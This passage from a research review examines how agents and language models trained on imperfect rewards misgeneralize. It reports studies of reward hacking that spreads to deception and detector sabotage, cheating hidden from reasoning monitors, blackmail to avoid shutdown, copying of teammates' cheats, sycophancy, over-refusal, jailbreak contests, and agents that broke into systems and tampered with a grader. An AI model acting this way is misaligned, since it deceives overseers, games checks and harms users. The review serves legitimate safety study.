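Below these shares, the agents remained skilful but pursued the corner, the dish or the surplus keys. In the dish task, the researchers had encouraged the error by including the dish's position six times in the agent's input, and training for much longer helped only slightly.

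Rare levels have little influence on ordinary training because it raises the average score, which they barely affect. Suppose finding the cheese is worth one point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most one point in each of those levels, so training it to find the cheese there would raise its average score by at most 0.01.

The proposed remedy is to choose levels by *regret*, which is

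regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score on it.

An automatic level-picker, called an adversary, searches for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. For the mouse that heads for the corner, these are the levels where the cheese is somewhere else. If the adversary picks only such levels, the average loss rises from 0.01 to as much as 1, so training has a large error to correct.

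The researchers prove a guarantee for an idealized version of this method. An agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret on any mixture of levels. If training brings worst-case regret to within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, and the guarantee weakens if it can't.

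Real level-pickers are less thorough. The researchers tested two. The simpler one draws levels at random from the training mix, keeps the 4,096 with the highest regret and returns to them. The more advanced one also alters copies of these levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse or other objects. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The researchers tried each picker with the exact best possible score and with an estimate of it, the highest score the agent had achieved on that level.

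With the cheese in the corner, all four combinations worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The advanced picker with exact scores worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. A rough calculation from the training settings suggests that the picker drew about 1.6 million new levels in each of the two cheese tasks. At 0.001%, about 16 of those would have been distinguishing, and keeping and copying them was apparently enough.

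These results are also relevant to the prediction that failures will be more common where somebody profits from finding them. In most conditions, the picker selected distinguishing levels far more often than chance. It searches for the agent's weaknesses as a food company might search for a recipe that people overeat, except that the agent learns from each weakness the picker finds.

### Where choosing by regret failed

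The standard pickers can only keep levels they have already drawn, so they had nothing to amplify when the mix contained no distinguishing levels. Most of them also failed when such levels were extremely rare. When the advanced picker was allowed to move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests, it created distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even when the original mix had none. However, someone first had to decide that these were the things to vary.

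Bad estimates of regret caused a different failure. In keys and chests, the advanced picker with estimated scores did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels contained few chests, so an agent seldom scored well there by luck, and its best score so far was a poor guide to the best possible score. The estimated regret was therefore too low on the levels where the agent had most to learn.

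When the researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese from square to square, some agents that mostly generalized well still missed it in a few places, failures that average scores can hide.

The picker's selection criterion also matters. The researchers tried selecting levels with the lowest achievable scores instead of using regret. This tends to select mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no behaviour earns anything. The resulting agents didn't perform well on any kind of level. Using regret avoids this problem because regret is zero wherever no agent could do better.

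This assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases, and training more heavily on those cases would then teach the agent the error.

### A satiating reward with a reset action

The failures so far came from what the agents had learned to pursue. As another safeguard, some researchers have proposed rewards that satiate, as thirst does, so that an agent gains nothing by going to extremes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a reward is safe when the agent can act on the drive itself.

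The agents had to solve small puzzles made of rooms, keys and doors. In the main one, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving it earns up to one point, with more for a faster solution. Metoyer added three needs, which are for new views, for picking things up and for opening or closing doors. Each need ranges from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until the agent does something that relieves it. If the needs are a, b and c, the total drive is

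D = a² + b² + c²,

and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the rewards over a whole game add up to 0.75 minus whatever drive is left at the end. No behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero, much like a drug that relieves hunger without food. The first reset at the start of a game gives a reward of 0.75. After that, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, D reaches 0.03 after 16 steps. The agent has then lost 0.03, and another reset only restores that amount. Resetting repeatedly therefore earns no more than resetting once, while an agent that also solves the puzzle gets the task reward as well. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each of two puzzles, solving the puzzle earned more than the most an agent could earn without solving it.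 On the best route that included the reset, the agent used it once or twice and then went on to the goal.

The agents did not find that route. Agents with the reset solved the main puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second puzzle, agents with the reset succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, and those without it succeeded in all 20. Agents with the reset ended their games with nearly all of the 0.75, but earned less than half the total reward of the best solutions.

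The records don't fit well with the idea that the agents were addicted to pressing the reset. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than expected by chance. Most had never learned the task. In 77 runs, the agent reached the goal at some point and later failed, but it had partly learned to reach the goal before its performance declined in only 7 of them.

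Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a long game, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect almost all the available reward. Choosing its actions more carefully would then earn it little more from keeping its needs low, and the rare reward for reaching the goal may be hard to detect among the frequent small ones. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and all the runs used nearly the same learning-algorithm settings, so other settings might have produced a different result.

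In one comparison without the reset, agents solved the main puzzle in 20 of 20 runs with the satiating reward and in 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. When the reset was available, agents could satisfy the satiating reward directly, and they solved the puzzle in only 1 of 20 runs, fewer than with the task reward alone.

A small penalty for each press of the reset restored success at the task. All 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.1 points, but only 3 did with a penalty of 0.01 points. In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best strategy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 points. The 0.1-point penalty is well above that threshold, and the 0.01-point penalty is slightly below it. Penalizing every press also provides the kind of prompt feedback that helps animals learn to avoid a trap.

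### A search over innate drives

Metoyer designed those needs by hand, and a process more like evolution might produce sturdier ones. In a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) let a search choose the drives. The four drives responded to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening a box or opening or closing a door. Each had a weight, an amount of relief and a rate of refilling, so twelve numbers described a full set. A weight could be negative, which would make the agent dislike the event.

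The search tested 120 candidates in generations of ten, drawing new candidates from around the more successful earlier ones. For comparison, Metoyer also tested 120 candidates chosen at random. Each candidate served as the innate reward for six new agents, three on each of two training puzzles, and its fitness was their average success rate over all of training. Including a second round of tests for the finalists, the two methods took 1,560 training runs.

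The winning set rewarded the first pickup, the first drop and the first door or box of each game, and only the need for new views refilled. Metoyer then tested the set on a puzzle that had not been used in the search, with 20 new agents for each reward.

| Reward | Learning score (0 to 1) | Runs that solved the new puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Drives from the evolution-like search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
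| Drives from the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs with task-specific events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched drives were useful outside the range that had shaped them, since they beat the random-search drives, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. They were still clearly worse than the three hand-designed needs from the earlier study. On this puzzle, one of those needs still responded to new views, but the other two responded only to picking up a key and opening the locked door. The hand-designed needs did better at least partly because their designer knew what mattered on this puzzle. On one of the training puzzles, where the same two needs responded to any pickup and any door, the hand-designed needs scored 0.073 and the searched drives scored 0.349.

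The searched drives may have been weak partly because of satiation. The new puzzle has several closed doors, and opening the first one satisfies the drive to open doors, so an agent could lose that drive before reaching the locked door. The hand-designed need lasted until the locked door opened. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation, and the two rewards also differ in other ways.

The analogy to evolution is limited. On the two training puzzles, the evolution-like search did no better than picking candidates at random, and the advantage on the new puzzle is based on a single winner from each method. The search also varied only twelve numbers, while genes can vary much more.

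### A shortcut the search never met

Metoyer then used the winning drives to train new agents on the main puzzle with the reset action, which was unavailable during the search. The learning score fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs in which agents solved the puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286 on the same puzzle, so the drives again seem to have been worse than having no drives.

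These agents had the reset from their first step, just as people today grow up in a world that already contains cigarettes and drugs. Their innate reward was out of distribution because the search had shaped it in a world without the reset. This result weakens the argument that people who learn from modern life from the beginning aren't a case of distribution shift. A learner can train entirely in the new conditions and still go wrong if its innate rewards came from the old ones.

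Metoyer predicted the collapse before running the test, based on the 0.64 that a first press would give the agent. Someone who thought of the reset could foresee the failure, but the search could not prepare the agent for it, because a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains", as Metoyer puts it. Australian predators were in the same position before cane toads arrived. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search, but has not yet tested whether that would produce drives that resist them.

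### What satiation protects against

The earlier study includes a more favourable test of satiation. Some agents got a fixed bonus for every pickup, with no satiation. In all 20 runs, they repeatedly dropped and picked up objects, about 297 times a game. Under the same settings, agents with satiating needs never did this in 100 runs. This supports the prediction that an agent will repeat a rewarded step when nothing limits the repeats.

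The protection depended on how fast the needs returned. With a different setting of the learning algorithm, none of the agents whose needs returned slowly kept repeating pickups, but 18 of 20 did when each need grew by 1/30 per step. These agents relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so their total reward from the needs was negative. In the second puzzle, nearly all agents stopped repeating pickups by the end of training.

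Satiation therefore seems to reduce the risk that an agent will endlessly repeat an act in the world, provided the need doesn't return too quickly. It offers much less protection when the agent can change the need directly. As advocates of capping reward expect, the cap meant that abandoning the task was never the best strategy, but the agents failed to learn the best strategy. A correct proof about an ideal agent can therefore be a poor predictor of what a particular learning algorithm will produce.

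In animals, satiation usually comes with the benefit it signals, because the stomach stretches only when something is in it. The designer of an artificial drive could aim for a similar link by making the need hard to change except by doing the task, or by penalizing every other way of changing it. Metoyer's agents could reset their needs at any time, in most runs without penalty. Real systems may not offer such easy access.

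### How small these systems are

All these agents are tiny by current standards. Those in the minimax regret experiments moved around a 13-by-13 grid, and each took between 40 minutes and about two hours to train on one graphics processor. Metoyer's 1,560 training runs cost about $22 in total. Langosco and colleagues, the minimax regret researchers and Metoyer all used the same learning algorithm, so some of the failures may be specific to it.

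The agents also began with no knowledge. A mouse in a maze has no concept of cheese until training gives it one. In this respect it resembles human ancestors, who had no concept of fitness, more than it resembles a model that has read about its designers' intentions. Greater size could help or hurt. The minimax regret researchers expect more capable systems to be better at finding the rare levels that expose a wrong goal, but they also note that a more capable agent with a wrong goal would pursue it with greater ability.

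## Language models trained on imperfect rewards

Language models often get less reliable rewards than game-playing agents do. A game can register whether an agent has touched the coin, but no program can determine for certain whether a chatbot's answer is good. Developers therefore train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. For programming tasks they often use automated tests instead.

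Few experiments on language models set out to test any of the seven predictions, so most of the evidence bears on them indirectly.

### Pushing a reward model too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder against a reward model. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the large one, and then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores, which represented what people wanted, rose to a peak and then fell.

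In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues found that the true score closely followed

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the true score is back where it started. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, held up better.

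Newer training methods have not removed the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. They found a similar rise and fall, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data.

These results fit the prediction about open-ended responses, because the small reward model keeps giving higher scores to answers unlike any it learned from, much as flies keep landing on surfaces that polarize light more than water does. The fall in the true score suggests that the reward model's errors get worse outside its training range. Luck could also inflate the reward model's scores, since the highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate, but if the errors followed the same bell curve everywhere, luck would only slow the rise in the true score, not reverse it. The experiment tested the reward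 model, so it doesn't show whether the language model itself learns to prefer exaggerated cues.

### What happens to things the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a theorem about the same problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose people value several things that all use limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Once an optimizer has maximized the proxy, everything the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If something omitted were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

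Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two valued things, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing x drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, because 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2^0 is 1. The table follows an optimizer from two starting points, on the assumption that it uses up spare resources before cutting y.

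| Starting point | Value at the start | Value once spare resources are gone | Value when x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In both cases value rises and then falls, but only the first optimizer ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claimed that, under a technical condition, optimizing a proxy eventually leads to a loss. Neth points out that their result guarantees a loss only if what the proxy omits can fall far enough. Starting from (2, 2), the floor at y = 0 prevents a loss. If y could fall to −2, the same optimizer would end with a value of about 2.30. The technical condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower bound, although proxies can fail under those measures too.

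Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if something the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and every achievable state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the current state. It holds at (3, 3), since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). When the condition holds, fully maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. A reward that ignores honesty can therefore do more damage to a model that is already fairly honest.

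The theorem doesn't test any of the seven predictions, but it helps show when a divergence will be harmful. It describes only the end of the process, and developers usually stop long before that. Neth suggests stopping as soon as true value starts to fall. In the second row of the table, this would give a value of 6 instead of 4.25. But the fall is hard to notice, because people use proxies when they can't measure true value.

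### More than one judge

If relying on one cue is dangerous, using several reward models should be safer than using one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in a setting like Gao's, and in some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons. Judging each answer by the lowest score any of the reward models gave it almost eliminated the fall in true score for the pick-the-best method.

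Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. Groups of models that were pretrained separately did better than groups that shared the same pretraining.

Both results support the prediction that *independent* cues protect. They also fit the case of the jewel beetles, whose several cues failed when a bottle matched them all. But adding reward models also adds computing power and averages out noise, so independence may not explain all of the gain.

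### Training on cases and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in their safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools.

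The researchers first tried to fix this by training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which a model with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only the transcripts in which the model declined. They then tried other kinds of training material. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

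| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the model also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More cases with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

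The second row fits poorly with the prediction about narrow training. These cases were designed as distinguishing situations, in which the model's assigned goal called for one action and its developers' intention for another, yet training on thousands of them had little effect. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a clear difference. One possible reason is that the model in the plain transcripts often ignored the chance to misbehave, so the transcripts showed the right action without showing that the model had chosen it over misbehaving.

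Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered the measured misbehaviour without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The advice data was very different from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. This approach needed about a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment. These results seem to have come mostly from the quality of the reasoning rather than the breadth of the data. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that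 step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

A different experiment gives better evidence that broader training helps. Kutasov and colleagues took existing safety exercises, kept the users' requests the same, and added descriptions of software tools the task didn't need, as well as more varied instructions. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially. Varied layouts alone had not made CoinRun agents prefer the coin. But these safety exercises already rewarded the right behaviour over the wrong one, and the variety may have helped the model apply the right behaviour in settings with tools.

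Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one comparison. Such material gives the model ideas about its intended character instead of rewarding particular acts. Natural selection could never give organisms ideas about fitness in this way. All of these numbers come from invented scenarios, and Anthropic cautions in another study that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

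### Whether later training undoes earlier lessons

Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when such lessons should last. Its agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and learns by counting how often its environment has rewarded each.

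In a simplified version, an agent breaks a rule as often as its past situations rewarded doing so. If 90 of its 100 past situations rewarded good conduct, it breaks the rule 10% of the time. It then moves to a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. After 20 such tasks it breaks the rule 25% of the time (30/120), and after 80 it does so half of the time. An agent that started with 1,000 situations in the same proportion would need 800 tasks to reach half. Good conduct is therefore harder to undo in an agent with more experience, unless the agent forgets the older situations. In both examples, violations become more frequent well before the agent breaks the rule most of the time.

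This agrees with the prediction that a learner shaped only by task success will fail once something else matters. The support is weak because Brennan and colleagues built that result into the model's assumptions and tested it only on small neural networks. It also doesn't conflict with Kutasov's result, since Claude's later training may have rewarded good conduct as well as finished tasks.

### Penalties that reach only visible errors

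Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run in which training pressure had reached this reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of cheats, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1).

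Google's run differs slightly from the prediction about late or hidden penalties, because an error could go unpenalized if it became harder to see. A quoll that eats a toad gets sick whether or not anyone is watching, but this model's penalty depended partly on what it wrote. The result is still consistent with the general idea that feedback corrects only the errors it reaches.

Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure, which makes it less likely that they declined under pressure for some unrelated reason as training went on. OpenAI researchers also found in 2025 that models under strong pressure of this kind kept cheating and concealed their intent. Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not be a complete solution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that other researchers found concealment even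 when they penalized only a model's final actions.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied whether learning to cheat on one kind of task changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew could be cheated in these ways. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

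The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. After safety training in ordinary chat, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, which supports the prediction about narrow training more directly than Kutasov's advice data does.

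When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The other misbehaviour apparently came less from the habit of cheating than from what cheating implied about the kind of system the model was. The animal cases have no parallel to this. A mayfly that mistakes a road for water, for example, doesn't become worse at finding a mate. The seven features describe drives that fail one at a time, so they would not have predicted this result.

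The experiment can't show how often such spread happens unaided, because MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid studied a kind of spread that needs no training. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. The table gives results from four separate experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

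| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same mark, followed by a note that an audit had reversed it and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A cheat in the record shows an agent a method that works and is a sign that the system accepts it. The sign matters even without a method. When Vaid told lone agents only that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. But the method must matter too, or fewer agents would have copied rejected cheats.

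This result only partly supports the feedback prediction. Rejection was prompt and visible, and it reduced cheating, but much less than one bad meal reduces a planigale's interest in toads. The comparison is loose because an agent that reads about another agent's rejected cheat has lost nothing itself. Warnings worked well if they came early. In a team whose record had no labels, an honest agent's warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

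Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The models' parameters never changed, so there was little to preserve the habit. The cheating of MacDiarmid's model, by contrast, carried over to new settings because training had changed the model's parameters.

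The effect isn't universal. With an accepted cheat in view, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### When approval becomes the reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of extravagant flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

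Approval and help differ when, for example, a user wants praise for a bad plan. The user rates the response immediately, but the harm from following the plan may appear months later, or OpenAI may never learn of it. OpenAI also compared versions of the model by how much users liked them, much as a food company keeps the recipe that sells. The episode therefore matches two predictions, one about late feedback and one about parties that gain from a failure, although nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make a flattering model.

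OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The ratings may not fully explain the flattery, because the update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison without the new reward. Unlike an appetite for sugar and the other human cases, the update could be reversed, and OpenAI withdrew it quickly.

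### Three predictions with thinner evidence

People who profit from failures, or enjoy finding them, find many. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants tried 1.8 million times to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. These results fit the prediction, but a proper test would also need the failure rate on unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed to cause trouble.

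If training penalizes one kind of mistake more than another, the model should err towards the one penalized less. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave models 250 harmless requests that superficially resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). With its standard instructions, Llama 2, whose developers had put great weight on avoiding harmful answers, refused 38% of them outright. This fits the prediction, but the model may simply have reacted to words like "kill". Training two copies of a model with opposite penalties would separate these explanations, but the study did not do this.

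The closest evidence on repeatable means is an incident that Brennan and colleagues recount. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the assigned tasks. This looks like a means crowding out an end, although the agents may have studied the grader because they expected that to raise their scores. There was no comparison group of agents with limited or no ability to study it.

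### Differences between models

Models differ widely in how readily they copy a cheat. In another experiment, Vaid gave three OpenAI models records with different numbers of accepted cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
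| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, so training on imperfect rewards doesn't always produce a model that cheats often. We can't tell from the comparison which of the seven features matters, because the models differ in many ways. All three models in the table come from OpenAI, so the differences among them can't be due to having different developers.

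Results also depend on the test. When it saw no accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 44% of cases here, but in only 4% in an earlier experiment where it saw a record of honest work. The ranking of developers may change too. In these experiments the OpenAI models copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not, but Vaid cites another study, of different models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A low rate of cheating in one set of scenarios is therefore limited evidence about how the same model will behave in another.
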